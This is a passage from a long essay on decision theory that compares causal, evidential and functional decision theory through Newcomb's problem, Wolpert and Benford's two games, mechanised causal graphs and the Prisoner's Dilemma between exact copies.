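The clash also works in the other direction. If the agent really did choose independently of the forecast, with probability 3/4, one-boxers and two-boxers would be equally likely to receive a forecast of two boxes. If that chance were 99%, the predictor would be right about 99% of the two-boxers but only 1% of the one-boxers. The agent could then lower the predictor's accuracy by one-boxing, although Fearful said that only the predictor could set it.

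The combined game has a problem even when the agent's choice is certain. If the predictor is perfect, an agent who is certain to take one box makes it certain that the predictor forecast one box. But in Realist's game, only the predictor sets P(g).

A longer version of *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* also checks the other ways of mixing the games. If the agent sets P(y) and the predictor sets P(g), with the choice independent of the forecast, the result is Realist's game. If both players can use either kind of strategy, some pairs of strategies contradict each other, as before. Wolpert and Benford call such a game "over-played", and conclude that anyone who formalises the story has to pick Fearful's game or Realist's. The proof doesn't use the payoffs, so it holds whether the predictor wants to help or harm the agent.

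They call perfect prediction a "red herring" because the proof needs only α above 1/2. If the predictor is right 60% of the time and three quarters of people take both boxes, the shares in the first two rows would be about 82% and 67%. These are closer together but still unequal, so the choices are not independent of the forecasts. Many philosophers had worried that a perfect predictor would need a time machine, but the two readings conflict even if she is imperfect.

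Accuracy still affects what the agent should do in Fearful's game. One-boxing is better there only if α × $1,000,000 exceeds α × $1,000 + (1 − α) × $1,001,000, which requires α to be above 0.5005. Below that, Fearful should take both boxes too.

### What stays fixed when the choice changes?

The two factorisations can't explain the disagreement by themselves, because every joint distribution has both. In the table above, the probability that someone takes two boxes and the predictor foresees it is 0.7425. We can calculate this as 0.75 × 0.99, starting with the choice, or as 0.745 × 0.9966, starting with the forecast. A one-boxer and a two-boxer can accept all the numbers in the table and both calculations, but they disagree about which factor would stay the same if the agent chose differently.

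This is easiest to see in the cases the proof allows. Suppose an agent is certain to take two boxes and the predictor is 99% likely to have foreseen it. The choice is trivially independent of the forecast, so Realist can accept this distribution, and so can Fearful. They still disagree about whether the agent should switch. Fearful keeps P(g | y) fixed, so switching to one box raises the expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,000. Realist keeps P(g) fixed, so switching lowers it from $11,000 to $10,000.

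Wolpert and Benford say that, if only the two certain strategies are available, the agent does better by choosing one box and getting $1,000,000. This is true if the predictor's accuracy stays fixed while the agent compares the strategies, but Realist denies that it does.

The joint distribution doesn't settle the question either. If the agent is certain to take two boxes, P(g | one box) is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so Wolpert and Benford require the predictor to be accurate only about choices that have some chance of happening. To say what would have been in the opaque box if this agent had taken only one box, we have to add something to the distribution, and the two sides add different things.

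A two-boxer can reply that the story needs no additions, because in it the predictor fills the box before the agent chooses and nothing travels back in time. On this view the story describes only Realist's game, and Fearful has misread it. Wolpert and Benford partly concede this in a footnote, where they note that writing Fearful's game as an ordinary game in stages would require the agent to move first and the predictor to respond, which contradicts the story's order of events. They see this as a reason to use their extended game theory, but a two-boxer will reject Fearful's game because of it.

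Wolpert and Benford's analysis doesn't involve time, which they consider a strength. It applies equally if the predictor acts after the agent has chosen, or even watches the agent choose. Fearful then worries about being seen, and Realist has to believe that the agent can hide its choice so well that the predictor can only guess. Wolpert and Benford think reversing the order makes it clearer how much the two sets of assumptions differ.

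A defender of CDT, though, would say the reversal shows that the analysis leaves out the distinction on which CDT depends, which is whether the agent's act causes the money to be in the box. If the predictor watches the agent take one box and then puts a million dollars in it, the act does cause the money to be there, so a CDT agent takes one box in this version and two boxes in the original.

The two-boxer still has to explain how the predictor can be so accurate if the agent's choice doesn't affect her forecast. The smoking lesion from the opening section suggests an answer. In that case, smoking is strong evidence of cancer, but intervening on it changes nobody's risk. Similarly, a two-boxer can accept that the table describes people who chose in the ordinary way, while holding that intervening on the choice wouldn't change the forecast. A graph in which a common cause produces both the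 choice and the forecast can have the accuracy Fearful wants and the timing Realist wants.

The proof doesn't rule this out. It shows that a single distribution can't make the forecast both accurate and independent of an uncertain choice, but the two-boxer uses one distribution for observed choices and another for interventions. Wolpert and Benford would object that this brings in causality, which they consider controversial, while their solution needs only probability theory and the standard axioms of expected utility. But those axioms don't determine which player sets which factor. Fearful's assumption that the predictor's accuracy stays the same whatever the agent does is already a claim about what the agent can influence.

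One-boxers also have reason to object to Fearful's game, because it doesn't explain why the accuracy would stay fixed. EDT and FDT agents take one box for different reasons, but with only y and g in the model they make the same calculation. In XOR blackmail, however, the EDT agent pays and the FDT agent refuses, so a model that can't distinguish them can't fully represent the dispute between FDT and CDT.

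Wolpert and Benford show that an accurate predictor and an unrestricted, independent choice cannot belong to the same joint distribution. This is good evidence that people on opposite sides often have different models in mind. It is weaker evidence that everyone would agree once the problem was stated fully. A full statement would have to include what stays fixed when the choice changes, and the counterfactual view also predicts agreement once that is specified.

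### Other gaps in the story

Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, reports that the philosopher Isaac Levi had blamed the puzzle on a failure to specify the conditions of the choice much earlier, in *Newcomb's many problems*, which first appeared in 1975.

For example, "she is nearly always right" could describe either P(g | y) or P(y | g). Suppose the predictor makes 100,000 forecasts, and 99% of each kind come true. She forecasts one box for 100 people, and 99 of them take one box. She forecasts two boxes for the other 99,900, and 999 of them take one box. Of the 1,098 one-boxers, only 99, or 9%, find the million. Someone who hears that her forecasts come true 99% of the time may easily assume that 99% of one-boxers find it. The story has to rule out cases like this before Fearful's sum applies.

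People may also fill in the details differently because they disagree about what the predictor is. Someone who thinks of her as a skilled psychologist, or perhaps a conjuror, will find her record impressive but compatible with ordinary cause and effect, and may then feel safe taking both boxes. Someone who thinks such a record calls for a new understanding of how the world works will be more willing to take only one.

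The predictor's accuracy may also depend on the stakes. If the clear box held one cent, almost everybody would leave it behind, and if it held $100 million, almost everybody would take it. Each person would switch at some amount in between. Close to that amount, tiny disturbances in the brain might decide the choice, and a predictor bound by ordinary physics might do no better than guess. Whether she could still be 99% accurate there depends on how she works, which the story leaves out.

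Beliefs about the predictor may explain why many people choose as they do, but they can't explain the whole disagreement. David Lewis accepted the story as told and admitted that two-boxers end up poorer, but still thought taking both boxes was rational. A defender of FDT doesn't have to believe in strange physics either. FDT recommends taking one box even if the predictor uses the quite ordinary method of working out what the agent's decision procedure will return.

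The economist John Geanakoplos described the problem as a single game in *The Hangman's Paradox and Newcomb's Paradox as Psychological Games* (1996). In his version, the predictor is God, and the man facing the boxes does worse because he has an extra option. If he could take only the opaque box, God would expect him to take it, and with Newcomb's figures he would get $1,000,000. Once he is also allowed to take both boxes, God expects him to use this dominant option, and he gets $1,000.

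In many games, a player would be better off with fewer options. An army that burns its bridges, for example, may frighten off an enemy who would otherwise expect it to retreat. Geanakoplos thought that Newcomb's problem needed a special framework, called psychological games, in which payoffs may depend on what people believe as well as what they do. God's expectation can then affect the payoff directly, so we don't have to treat filling the box as another player's move.

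This gives a two-boxer a good explanation of why one-boxers end up richer: God expected them to leave the $1,000. But it relies on the same assumption as Realist's game. Taking both boxes is dominant only if God's expectation stays fixed while we compare the man's options. If a different choice would have meant a different expectation, taking the extra $1,000 costs him a million. Describing God's expectation as part of the payoff doesn't settle whether we should hold it fixed.

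### Is the story incoherent?

A few philosophers think that the story has no correct answer on any reading. Maitzen and Wilson (2003) argue in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress* that nobody can solve the problem because nobody can understand it. To face Newcomb's choice, an agent must believe that the predictor has forecast how many boxes it will take. Maitzen and Wilson ask in what circumstances the agent will take the boxes.

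The circumstances must be ones in which the agent believes that the predictor has forecast how many boxes it will take. If the agent had no beliefs about a forecast, it would have no reason to leave $1,000 behind, and the answer would trivially be two boxes. But this description of the circumstances contains the phrase we were trying to explain, so we have to expand it again, without end. Since nobody can understand an infinitely long description, Maitzen and Wilson conclude that nobody understands the story. They think the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has a similar defect.

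The weak point is the demand that we write out the circumstances in full. Suppose the agent and the predictor have both read a page that gives the rules and states that both have read it. The predictor must work out what someone who has read that page will do. That describes her task completely, and the description is finite because a page can refer to itself without containing a copy of itself.

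Maitzen and Wilson make a more useful point about dropping the predictor and simply giving the agent some conditional probabilities. They reply that the probability of a full box given one-boxing is undefined if a rational agent is certain not to take one box. This is the same gap in the joint distribution that left Fearful and Realist free to disagree. A usable model therefore has to include a rule for options the agent won't take, though the gap doesn't make the problem unintelligible.

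Slezak disagrees with Levi and with Maitzen and Wilson. He thinks the story is perfectly clear but paradoxical, like the sentence "This sentence is false". In his analysis, the agent tries to choose the opposite of whatever the predictor forecasts, and the predictor forecasts whatever the agent chooses, so the agent chooses the opposite of what it chooses. He describes Newcomb's problem as a Prisoner's Dilemma against oneself, with the predictor acting as a mirror.

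Richard Jeffrey, a leading developer of EDT, also came to doubt the problem, eventually comparing it to M. C. Escher's staircase, on which you keep climbing and end up where you started. Slezak (2006) lists several others who hold this "no box" view, including Roy Sorensen and Graham Priest. Simon Burgess, however, defends the problem as legitimate in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*.

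Saying that Newcomb's problem could never happen is different from saying that its story contradicts itself. In *against newcomb*, thiagovscoelho (2025) holds that the problem never happens, and that anyone who thinks they are in it should think again. The post opens by quoting the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who said that such a situation "simply cannot occur". Even if Mackie was right, people could still disagree about what it would be rational to do in that situation, as they do about many impossible cases.

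Slezak's contradiction requires the agent to do the opposite of what the predictor forecast, but nothing in Newcomb's story requires this. A two-boxer would take both boxes whichever forecast the predictor made, so if she forecast two boxes, the forecast and the choice agree. They also agree if she forecast one box and the agent takes one. Both outcomes are consistent, while assigning either truth value to the liar sentence produces a contradiction. Slezak's formula better describes the CDT agent in Death in Damascus, who wants to be in whichever city Death did not predict.

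## Do the theories still differ when the causal graph is fixed?

In the opening section, the CDT agent and the FDT agent used different graphs for Newcomb's problem, so we could not tell whether their rules differed or only their models. We can test this by giving both agents the same graph and probabilities and seeing what each does.

### One graph, two interventions

The common cause at the top of the graph is Procedure, the output of the agent's way of deciding, which is either "one box" or "two boxes". Procedure has arrows to Act and Prediction. Prediction has an arrow to Box, and Act and Box determine the money. Suppose that the act always matches Procedure and that the prediction matches it 99% of the time.

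An intervention can set Act to something that Procedure did not return, so there are four expected payoffs to work out:

| | The agent takes one box | The agent takes two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure returns "one box" | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Procedure returns "two boxes" | $10,000 | $11,000 |

A CDT agent intervenes on Act, which does not change the probabilities for Procedure, so it compares the two cells within a single row. If it is unsure what its procedure will return, it averages the rows. At even odds, taking one box has an expected value of $500,000 and taking both has an expected value of $501,000.

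An FDT agent intervenes on Procedure, and Act changes with it, so the agent compares only two cells: the top left ($990,000) and the bottom right ($11,000).

Both calculations use the same probabilities. The agents can agree about all four cells, and each can work out what the other's intervention would yield, but they still choose differently.

A CDT agent might reject this graph on the grounds that the output of an abstract procedure is not a physical cause. In *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, Altair gives the agent a reason to accept such a node, using two distant calculators that compute the same product, much like those in the opening section. Before anyone knows the product, we assign a probability of one half to its third digit being even. If one calculator shows an odd third digit, the probability that the other shows an even one should fall almost to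 zero, but a graph with no link between the calculators leaves it at one half.

We need a node for the product itself. Nodes for the physical state of each machine aren't enough, because once we know that both machines multiply correctly, learning about any history they share wouldn't help us predict their outputs. This argument is about what to believe, not how to choose, so a CDT agent that wants accurate beliefs about its predictor can include a node for its own procedure's output and still intervene on its act.

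Yudkowsky and Soares object to the cells that the FDT agent ignores. They think a CDT agent imagines its body acting differently while its decision function returns the same output, which they consider impossible. Schwarz replies that defenders of CDT need not imagine this, because when we ask what would happen if the agent took one box, we consider a case in which its decision function returns "one box".

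Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* describes the usual way to make such a case precise. In a deterministic world, only the agent's actual act fits the past and the laws of nature, so imagining a different act requires a small violation of the laws, a "miracle", at or shortly before the moment of choice. Everything earlier stays almost exactly as it was, including the contents of the box.

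On that account, Procedure combines two things that a CDT agent would keep separate, the disposition the predictor studied yesterday and the agent's reasoning today. If we give each its own node, the CDT agent can intervene on today's reasoning, and its figures do not change. An FDT agent will object that the prediction and today's reasoning both depend on the output of the same function, so it makes no sense to vary one without the other. The extra detail only moves the disagreement to a different pair of nodes.

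The shape of the graph does not determine which node to set either. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the smoking lesion, the agent values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000. If we rename the predisposition "lesion" and the empty box "death" in a CDT agent's graph for Newcomb's problem, we get its graph for smoking. Intervening on the common cause would yield $990,000 for having no lesion and abstaining, and $11,000 for having the lesion and smoking. An agent that reasoned this way would abstain, even though abstaining does not prevent the lesion.

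FDT agents smoke in the Smoking Lesion problem. In the FDT graph for this problem, the decision function has an arrow to the act but none to the cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares justify treating a lesion differently from a predictor by saying that only the predictor reasons about the agent. So FDT is not just the rule "set the common cause". Its defenders need a reason to treat the decision function, but not the lesion, as something the agent sets, and the causal arrows do not provide one.

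### Is the decision node part of the model?

Whether the two agents faced the same model depends on whether we count the location of the decision as part of the model. Decision analysts often use influence diagrams, graphs in which a square marks the decision. The modeller assigns the square no probabilities because the agent is about to choose its value. A game similarly specifies who moves and what they can do. By this convention, the graph above is incomplete until we mark the decision. Maximising expected utility means taking two boxes if we put the square at Act, but one box if we put it at Procedure.

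Timeless Decision Theory is an earlier relative of FDT that Yudkowsky proposed in 2010. As Altair describes it, the agent adds a node for the output of its own algorithm, draws arrows from it to everything that runs the same algorithm, and treats the new node as the decision node. It then "analyzes this network like CDT would". This is good evidence for the modelling view, because the agent keeps CDT's formula and, apart from the additions to the graph, changes only which node is the decision node.

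CDT agents also agree with FDT agents about what setting the higher node would achieve. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a CDT agent a binding commitment to take one box, before the predictor makes her forecast. The agent would accept at once, because the commitment would cause her to fill the box. It would refuse a similar commitment not to smoke, because that would not reduce its risk of cancer.

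A defender of CDT can accept all this and still object to moving the decision node. They can argue that the agent in Newcomb's problem chooses between taking one box and taking both after the predictor has left, so a model that places the decision a day earlier, or in an abstract function, describes a different problem. A defender of FDT can reply that deliberating just is running the procedure, so an agent that is still deliberating has not yet settled what the procedure returns.

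Yudkowsky and Soares show that if the act causes every correlation between itself and the rest of the world, conditioning on the act, intervening on it and intervening on the procedure that produces it all give the same expected value. Somebody deciding whether to carry an umbrella gets the same answer whether the decision node is placed at the act or at the procedure. The usual convention is to place it at the act, but its success in ordinary decisions like this is no evidence for using it when there is a predictor.

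The other possibility is to leave the decision node out of the model. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) warn that their graphs are not influence diagrams, because decisions have probabilities like every other variable. They say the disagreement between causal and evidential theorists is about how to use those probabilities to calculate expected utility.

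CDT and FDT still disagree after we fix a model that contains only causal facts and probabilities. The strategy view is then literally correct, because the two agents act differently in a model they both accept. But the graph also supports the counterfactual view's explanation of why they act differently. Both agents agree on what follows from setting Act and what follows from setting Procedure. They disagree about which of these results describes what would happen if they chose otherwise or, as Schwarz would prefer to put it, which should guide a choice.

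### Mechanised causal graphs

MacDermott and colleagues replace the vague "predisposition" with the agent's strategy, which they represent in a *mechanised* causal graph. In such a graph, every ordinary variable has a partner, called its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its causes. The agent's strategy is the mechanism of its act. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the strategy to the act and to the prediction's mechanism, and from that mechanism to the prediction.

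They sort decision rules along two axes. The first is how the rule evaluates an option:

- An *evidential* rule conditions on the option.
- A *causal* rule intervenes in a graph of physical causes.
- A *functional* rule intervenes in a "logical-causal" graph, in which changing what a piece of source code does changes it everywhere the code runs.

The second axis concerns observations. An *updateful* rule chooses an act and conditions on what the agent has seen. An *updateless* rule chooses a strategy and does not condition on what the agent has seen. Ordinary CDT is causal and updateful, while FDT is functional and updateless:

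- CDT maximises E[ V | do(Act), Obs ] in a physical graph.
- FDT maximises E[ V | do(Strategy) ] in a logical-causal graph.

This simplifies FDT slightly, because Yudkowsky and Soares's formula chooses only the output for the current observation and not a whole strategy.

Combining the axes gives six rules, which MacDermott and colleagues apply to Newcomb's problem and two variants. In the transparent version, both boxes are glass, and the predictor puts in the million if she expects the agent to take only one box on seeing it there. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent plays against a program with the same source code.

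| Rule | What it does with an option | Newcomb | Transparent, million visible | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the act | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Sets the act, physical graph | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Sets the act, logical graph | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Conditions on the strategy | One box | One box | Cooperate |
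| Updateless CDT | Sets the strategy, physical graph | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Sets the strategy, logical graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Ordinary CDT is the only one of the six that takes both boxes in the original problem. Updateless CDT takes one box, even though its graph contains only physical causes. It does so because a physical causal chain leads from the agent's strategy to the prediction. An agent can therefore reach FDT's answer to Newcomb's problem without asking what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output.

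Updateful FDT sets the act, just as CDT does, and still takes one box. MacDermott and colleagues get this result by reversing the arrow between strategy and act, so that choosing an act logically affects the strategy and, through it, the prediction. They know of no earlier version of this rule, but they see some similarity to the work of philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who argued in 2012 that causal decision theorists should take one box. Yudkowsky and Soares also list Spohn among those who explored ideas similar to FDT.

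We can therefore make CDT's formula recommend one box in two ways, by moving the decision node to the strategy or by keeping it at the act and reversing the arrow from disposition to act. Both fit the modelling view. But an ordinary causal theorist will reject the reversed arrow as false, because what the agent does today doesn't cause the disposition that the predictor studied yesterday. Defending the arrow requires arguing that the graph should include dependence without causation.

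In the twin case, the disagreement is partly about the model, because the two theories use different graphs. If arrows stand for physical causes, the shared source code causes both players' strategies, and intervening on one player's strategy doesn't change the other's. In the logical graph, an arrow runs from the agent's strategy to its twin's, so setting the agent's strategy also changes the twin's. Updateless CDT shows that choosing a strategy instead of an act is not enough to make the agent cooperate.

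### Translating one kind of problem into the other

We can also compare the theories without graphs. An FDT problem can be a list that gives, for each strategy, the probability of every possible outcome if the agent's procedure returned that strategy.

A CDT problem can take the same form, with one restriction. If a course of events fits two strategies because the agent never reaches the point where they differ, both strategies must give it the same probability. This restriction expresses the idea that what an agent would have done in a situation that never arose has no effects.

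FDT's treatment of XOR blackmail violates this restriction. Suppose the predictor is perfect and there is a 10% chance of termites. A homeowner who would pay has a 10% chance of having termites and getting no letter, while one who would refuse has no chance of this. Yet somebody who gets no letter neither pays nor refuses, so having termites and no letter is consistent with both strategies. If the choice is what to do after getting a letter, FDT's list can't also be CDT's, even though both theories recommend refusing.

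Newcomb's problem satisfies the restriction trivially, since nothing that happens could fit both taking one box and taking two. FDT's list for it has two entries, worth $990,000 and $11,000. To turn this into the usual CDT problem, we have to add two things:

- the agent's probabilities for which strategy it actually has;
- what would happen if an agent with one strategy acted on the other.

The second item fills the top right and bottom left cells of the table at the start of this section. The other two cells must match FDT's figures. A CDT agent then averages over the strategies it might actually have, as before.

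FDT's list doesn't determine what goes in the missing cells. If we enter $991,000 in the top right and $10,000 in the bottom left, the contents of the box depend on the agent's actual strategy, and CDT's formula recommends taking two boxes. If we enter $11,000 and $990,000, the contents depend on the act, and the same formula recommends taking one box. Both versions satisfy the restriction. A defender of CDT has good grounds for choosing the first, because the predictor filled the box before the agent acted, but FDT's list leaves out that causal fact.

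Translating in the other direction can also fail for lack of information. A CDT agent that is certain it will take both boxes needs only the bottom row's figures, $10,000 and $11,000, and we can't calculate FDT's $990,000 from these.

Applying CDT requires knowing what would happen if the agent departed from its actual strategy while the prediction stayed the same. FDT does not use this information, so the two descriptions are not different notations for the same thing. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the modelling view, on which a careful modeller could convert either problem into the other without favouring either theory.

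### What if a mathematical function had a different output?

So far we have assumed that FDT's graph is available. Critics think nobody can draw it, because there is no general account of what would follow if a mathematical function returned a different output. Schwarz has two worries besides the one mentioned in the opening section, that in ordinary mathematics everything follows from a falsehood.

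One problem is that the agent's probabilities would become incoherent. While the agent supposes that its function returns "two boxes", it should presumably remain certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails that the function returns "one box". The agent would then be certain of some premises and reject what follows from them, which the laws of probability forbid. This gives Schwarz another reason to doubt that Joyce's proof carries over to FDT, since the proof assumes that probabilities remain coherent when the agent supposes something.

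He also worries about how far the change should spread. Suppose FDT gives one answer to this problem and another to some unrelated problem. If we imagine it answering the first differently, it is unclear whether we may keep its answer to the second fixed. If we can't, FDT might recommend an act in the first problem because of the benefits of a different act in the second.

In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that the gap leaves FDT without an answer even to Newcomb's problem. A realistic predictor runs a different algorithm from the agent's, though its output usually matches. To apply FDT, we have to know what the predictor's algorithm would return in the impossible case where the agent's algorithm returned a different output, and he thinks there is no fact about this.

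He thinks statistics can't fill the gap. If we ask only what the agent should expect on learning that its algorithm returns "one box", FDT becomes updateless EDT. He imagines a predictor who checks for a gene that correlates with two-boxing but that the agent's choice doesn't affect. Learning that it is disposed to take one box would be good news for the agent, so updateless EDT recommends taking one box. FDT is supposed to recommend taking two, as it does when the predictor goes by eye colour.

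We might try counting only correlations with other algorithms, which would exclude genes. Bentham's Bulldog responds with a version of the smoking lesion in which an algorithm checks whether someone has the lesion and, if so, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. The restricted theory would then imply that people should not smoke, even though smoking still does no harm.

MacDermott and colleagues are less worried about this. They agree that FDT has an "epistemic problem", because we can't yet say, even in principle, how an agent could discover a logical-causal graph. But they think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute. It requires only ordinary probabilities, and it seems to differ from FDT only in problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion. Accepting this substitute means giving up the distinction between a predictor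 and a mere correlation, which was the reason for introducing subjunctive dependence.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of an account of how to reason from logically impossible premises the "main drawback" of FDT relative to CDT, but they consider it a technical difficulty, not a philosophical one. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would be true if the twin prime conjecture were false, though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also has to answer only a narrow range of questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would differ if the agent's procedure returned something else. People seem to answer such questions fairly well.

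The comparison with mathematicians helps less than it seems to. Nobody knows whether the twin prime conjecture is true, so mathematicians who reason from its falsehood are partly dealing with their own uncertainty. An FDT agent may already be almost certain that it will take one box, but it still has to consider what would follow if its procedure returned "two boxes". Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to asking how elliptic curves would behave if Fermat's last theorem were false, which is a much harder kind of question because mathematicians have proved the theorem.

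In some cases an ordinary proof is enough. Suppose the predictor's program is the agent's program with every instruction renamed. Renaming doesn't affect what a program does, so if we assume that the agent's program returns "two boxes", we can prove that the predictor's does too. This works for exact copies and straightforward translations, but not for a predictor who is right 99% of the time by some other method, and Newcomb's story allows such a predictor.

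Bentham's Bulldog rejects another common reply, that CDT needs impossible suppositions too, saying that CDT never requires us to imagine that the initial state of the world determines one act while the agent performs another. The "miracle" in Kment's account breaks a law of nature but is not a logical contradiction, so CDT still avoids FDT's particular difficulty. We also have better evidence for CDT's graphs, because we can often find out what causes what by experiment.

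CDT's suppositions also have a drawback, which Kment illustrates with an example from Ahmed. An agent who is certain that the world is deterministic can raise an arm or keep it down. Each act is a bet on the proposition H that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws of nature together guarantee that the arm stays down.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | $10 | −$1 |
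| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

The agent can't affect the past or the laws, so CDT gives H the same probability for both acts and values raising the arm at $9 more than keeping it down. But H is false if the agent raises the arm and true if the arm stays down, so the agent loses $1 by raising it and gains $1 by keeping it down. Kment agrees with Ahmed that the agent should keep it down.

Kment concludes that an agent should use EDT on the assumption that facts it can't affect determine its act, and CDT on the assumption that they don't. It should then weight the two results by how probable it finds each assumption. So, on this view, an agent who is certain of determinism should take one box in Newcomb's problem. This is another view about what to hold fixed, and it can change the answer without changing the arrows or frequencies in the graph.

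### Supposing that one is a different kind of agent

Schwarz doesn't see why FDT needs an impossible supposition. He suggests that the agent could instead suppose, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem." This is an ordinary possibility, since some agents do choose A, whether or not they follow FDT. The agent would imagine being a different sort of agent, without having to imagine that mathematics is different.

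Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar variant, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They argue that this leads back to the original difficulty, because the predictor forecasts the output of the agent's actual function. For her forecast to match the imagined act, the agent must suppose that she would treat its actual function as if it behaved like the new one.

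This reply succeeds only if the predictor's forecast would still be about the old function. But in Newcomb's problem she studied the agent, so if the agent had been different, she would have studied that different agent and probably forecast its choice correctly. Schwarz's supposition therefore gives FDT's answer to Newcomb's problem without supposing anything mathematically impossible.

The two suppositions have different consequences when somebody else follows FDT. In Schwarz's Procreation case, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably never have been born, so Schwarz concludes that FDT recommends having them. If the man merely supposes that he is the kind of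 person who remains childless, his father's choice is unchanged, and he can avoid the misery.

Commenters on Schwarz's post objected that the case is inconsistent or badly specified. If the father chose for the same reasons as the son, the father's existence must have depended on the grandfather's choice, and so on back through the generations. If it didn't, father and son faced different problems and their choices need not match. Schwarz replied that he had said only that the son has reason to believe his father faced the same choice. Nobody in the exchange worked through FDT's calculation for that version, and it is hard to see how they could without a general account of FDT's counterfactuals.

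Read strictly causally, Schwarz's supposition means setting the agent's strategy in a graph of physical causes. MacDermott and colleagues call this updateless CDT. A defender of FDT who adopted it could still take one box in Newcomb's problem, but would have to defect against an exact copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

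## Should two copies cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma?

The Prisoner's Dilemma contains no predictor, and game theorists agree about how to write it down. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, two accomplices can each cooperate with the other by remaining silent or defect by confessing. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both remain silent, both get token sentences.

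Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, uses these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The payoffs are utilities, so they already include everything a player cares about, including any sympathy for the other. Let p be the probability that the other player cooperates. Then

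- cooperating is worth 3p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2p + 1;
- defecting is worth 4p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2p + 2.

Defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating, whatever p is. But two players who reason this way get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Now suppose the players are two computers in separate rooms, running the same program on the same inputs, and both know this. Neither can affect the other, but their outputs always match. A CDT agent uses the same p for both options and defects. An FDT agent treats its decision as setting the output of the shared program, which determines both players' acts. It therefore compares only the outcomes in which the acts match, 3 and 2, and cooperates.

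An FDT agent can cooperate even if the match is imperfect. If random faults mean that the other machine makes the same choice with probability m, cooperating is worth 3m + 1 × (1 − m) = 1 + 2m to the FDT agent, and defecting is worth 2m + 4 × (1 − m) = 4 − 2m. The agent therefore cooperates if m is above 0.75. It defects against a program that cooperates with everybody, because that program's choice does not depend on the FDT agent's procedure.

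### Why Soares relied on this case

In the exchange that MIRI published, Soares called the Prisoner's Dilemma the main case that easily shows FDT is more than a tool for formalising what game theorists already think. His correspondent trusted game theorists with any precisely stated problem, but game theorists stated this one precisely long ago and still recommend defecting. Two FDT agents with the same payoffs cooperate and do better than two agents who defect. This is Soares's clearest evidence that the theories disagree about the winning strategy, because the difference can't be blamed on a vague description of a predictor.

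Both sides accept the payoff matrix, but it omits the fact that the players run the same program, so they may still disagree about whether it is a complete model of the game between copies. Soares thought that game theorists had added an assumption, because he took their "common knowledge of rationality" to mean common knowledge of CDT.

### Common knowledge of rationality

A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Schwarz explains in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that game theorists often assume common knowledge both of the structure of the game and of the players' rationality. One of his examples shows why this matters:

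| | Column plays C1 | Column plays C2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays R1 | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Row plays R2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column does better with C2 whatever Row does. Row's best choice depends on what Column does, so she needs to know his payoffs and that he is rational. She can then expect him to play C2, and play R2 herself. In larger games, she may also need to know what he knows about her.

The argument for defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't require common knowledge of rationality. A player who doesn't know whether the other is rational still finds that defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating. Lehtinen cites Bernheim and Pearce, who showed that individually rational players never choose a strictly dominated strategy, which is one that does worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. So if the standard argument for defecting presupposes CDT, it does so in its definition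 of "rational", not in the assumption of common knowledge.

Game theorists generally call a player rational if they maximise expected utility. Schwarz writes that we don't need a new decision theory for games, and Lehtinen assumes that players' preferences over gambles are consistent enough for expected payoffs to represent them. Neither mentions causes. However, the sums above used the same p for cooperating and defecting, as CDT requires. An EDT agent playing against its copy also maximises expected utility, but it sets p to 1 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects, so it cooperates.

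Soares is therefore right that the standard result needs more than the usual definition of rationality, and that CDT would supply what is missing. But game theorists need not mean CDT when they say "rational". When two strangers play, neither player's choice is much evidence about the other's, so CDT, EDT and FDT agents can all use the same p for both options. Most of game theory would look the same whichever of these theories game theorists had in mind.

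Some standard arguments do assume that players reason alike. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. If a game has only one equilibrium, game theorists commonly predict that rational players will reach it. Schwarz points out that common knowledge of rationality does not guarantee this, and that we also seem to need to assume that each player can replicate the other's deliberation.

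That assumption comes close to making the players copies of each other, and its effect depends on which decision theory they follow. In another of Schwarz's examples, two friends want to meet at a party. They get 3 each if both go to party A, 2 each if both go to party B, and nothing if they miss each other. Suppose one of them knows the other will replicate her reasoning. If she follows EDT or FDT, she compares 3 with 2 and goes to A. If she follows CDT, she uses the replication to work out where her friend will be and then treats that as fixed, so if she is confident that he will go to B, she goes there too.

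### Binmore's reply

The game theorist Ken Binmore treats the disputed assumption as part of the game's definition. His *Playing Fair* (1994), as Lehtinen describes it, distinguishes modelling a game from analysing it. The modeller fixes the strategies, the payoffs and the players' information. The analyst then works out what rational players would do, and may not change the model.

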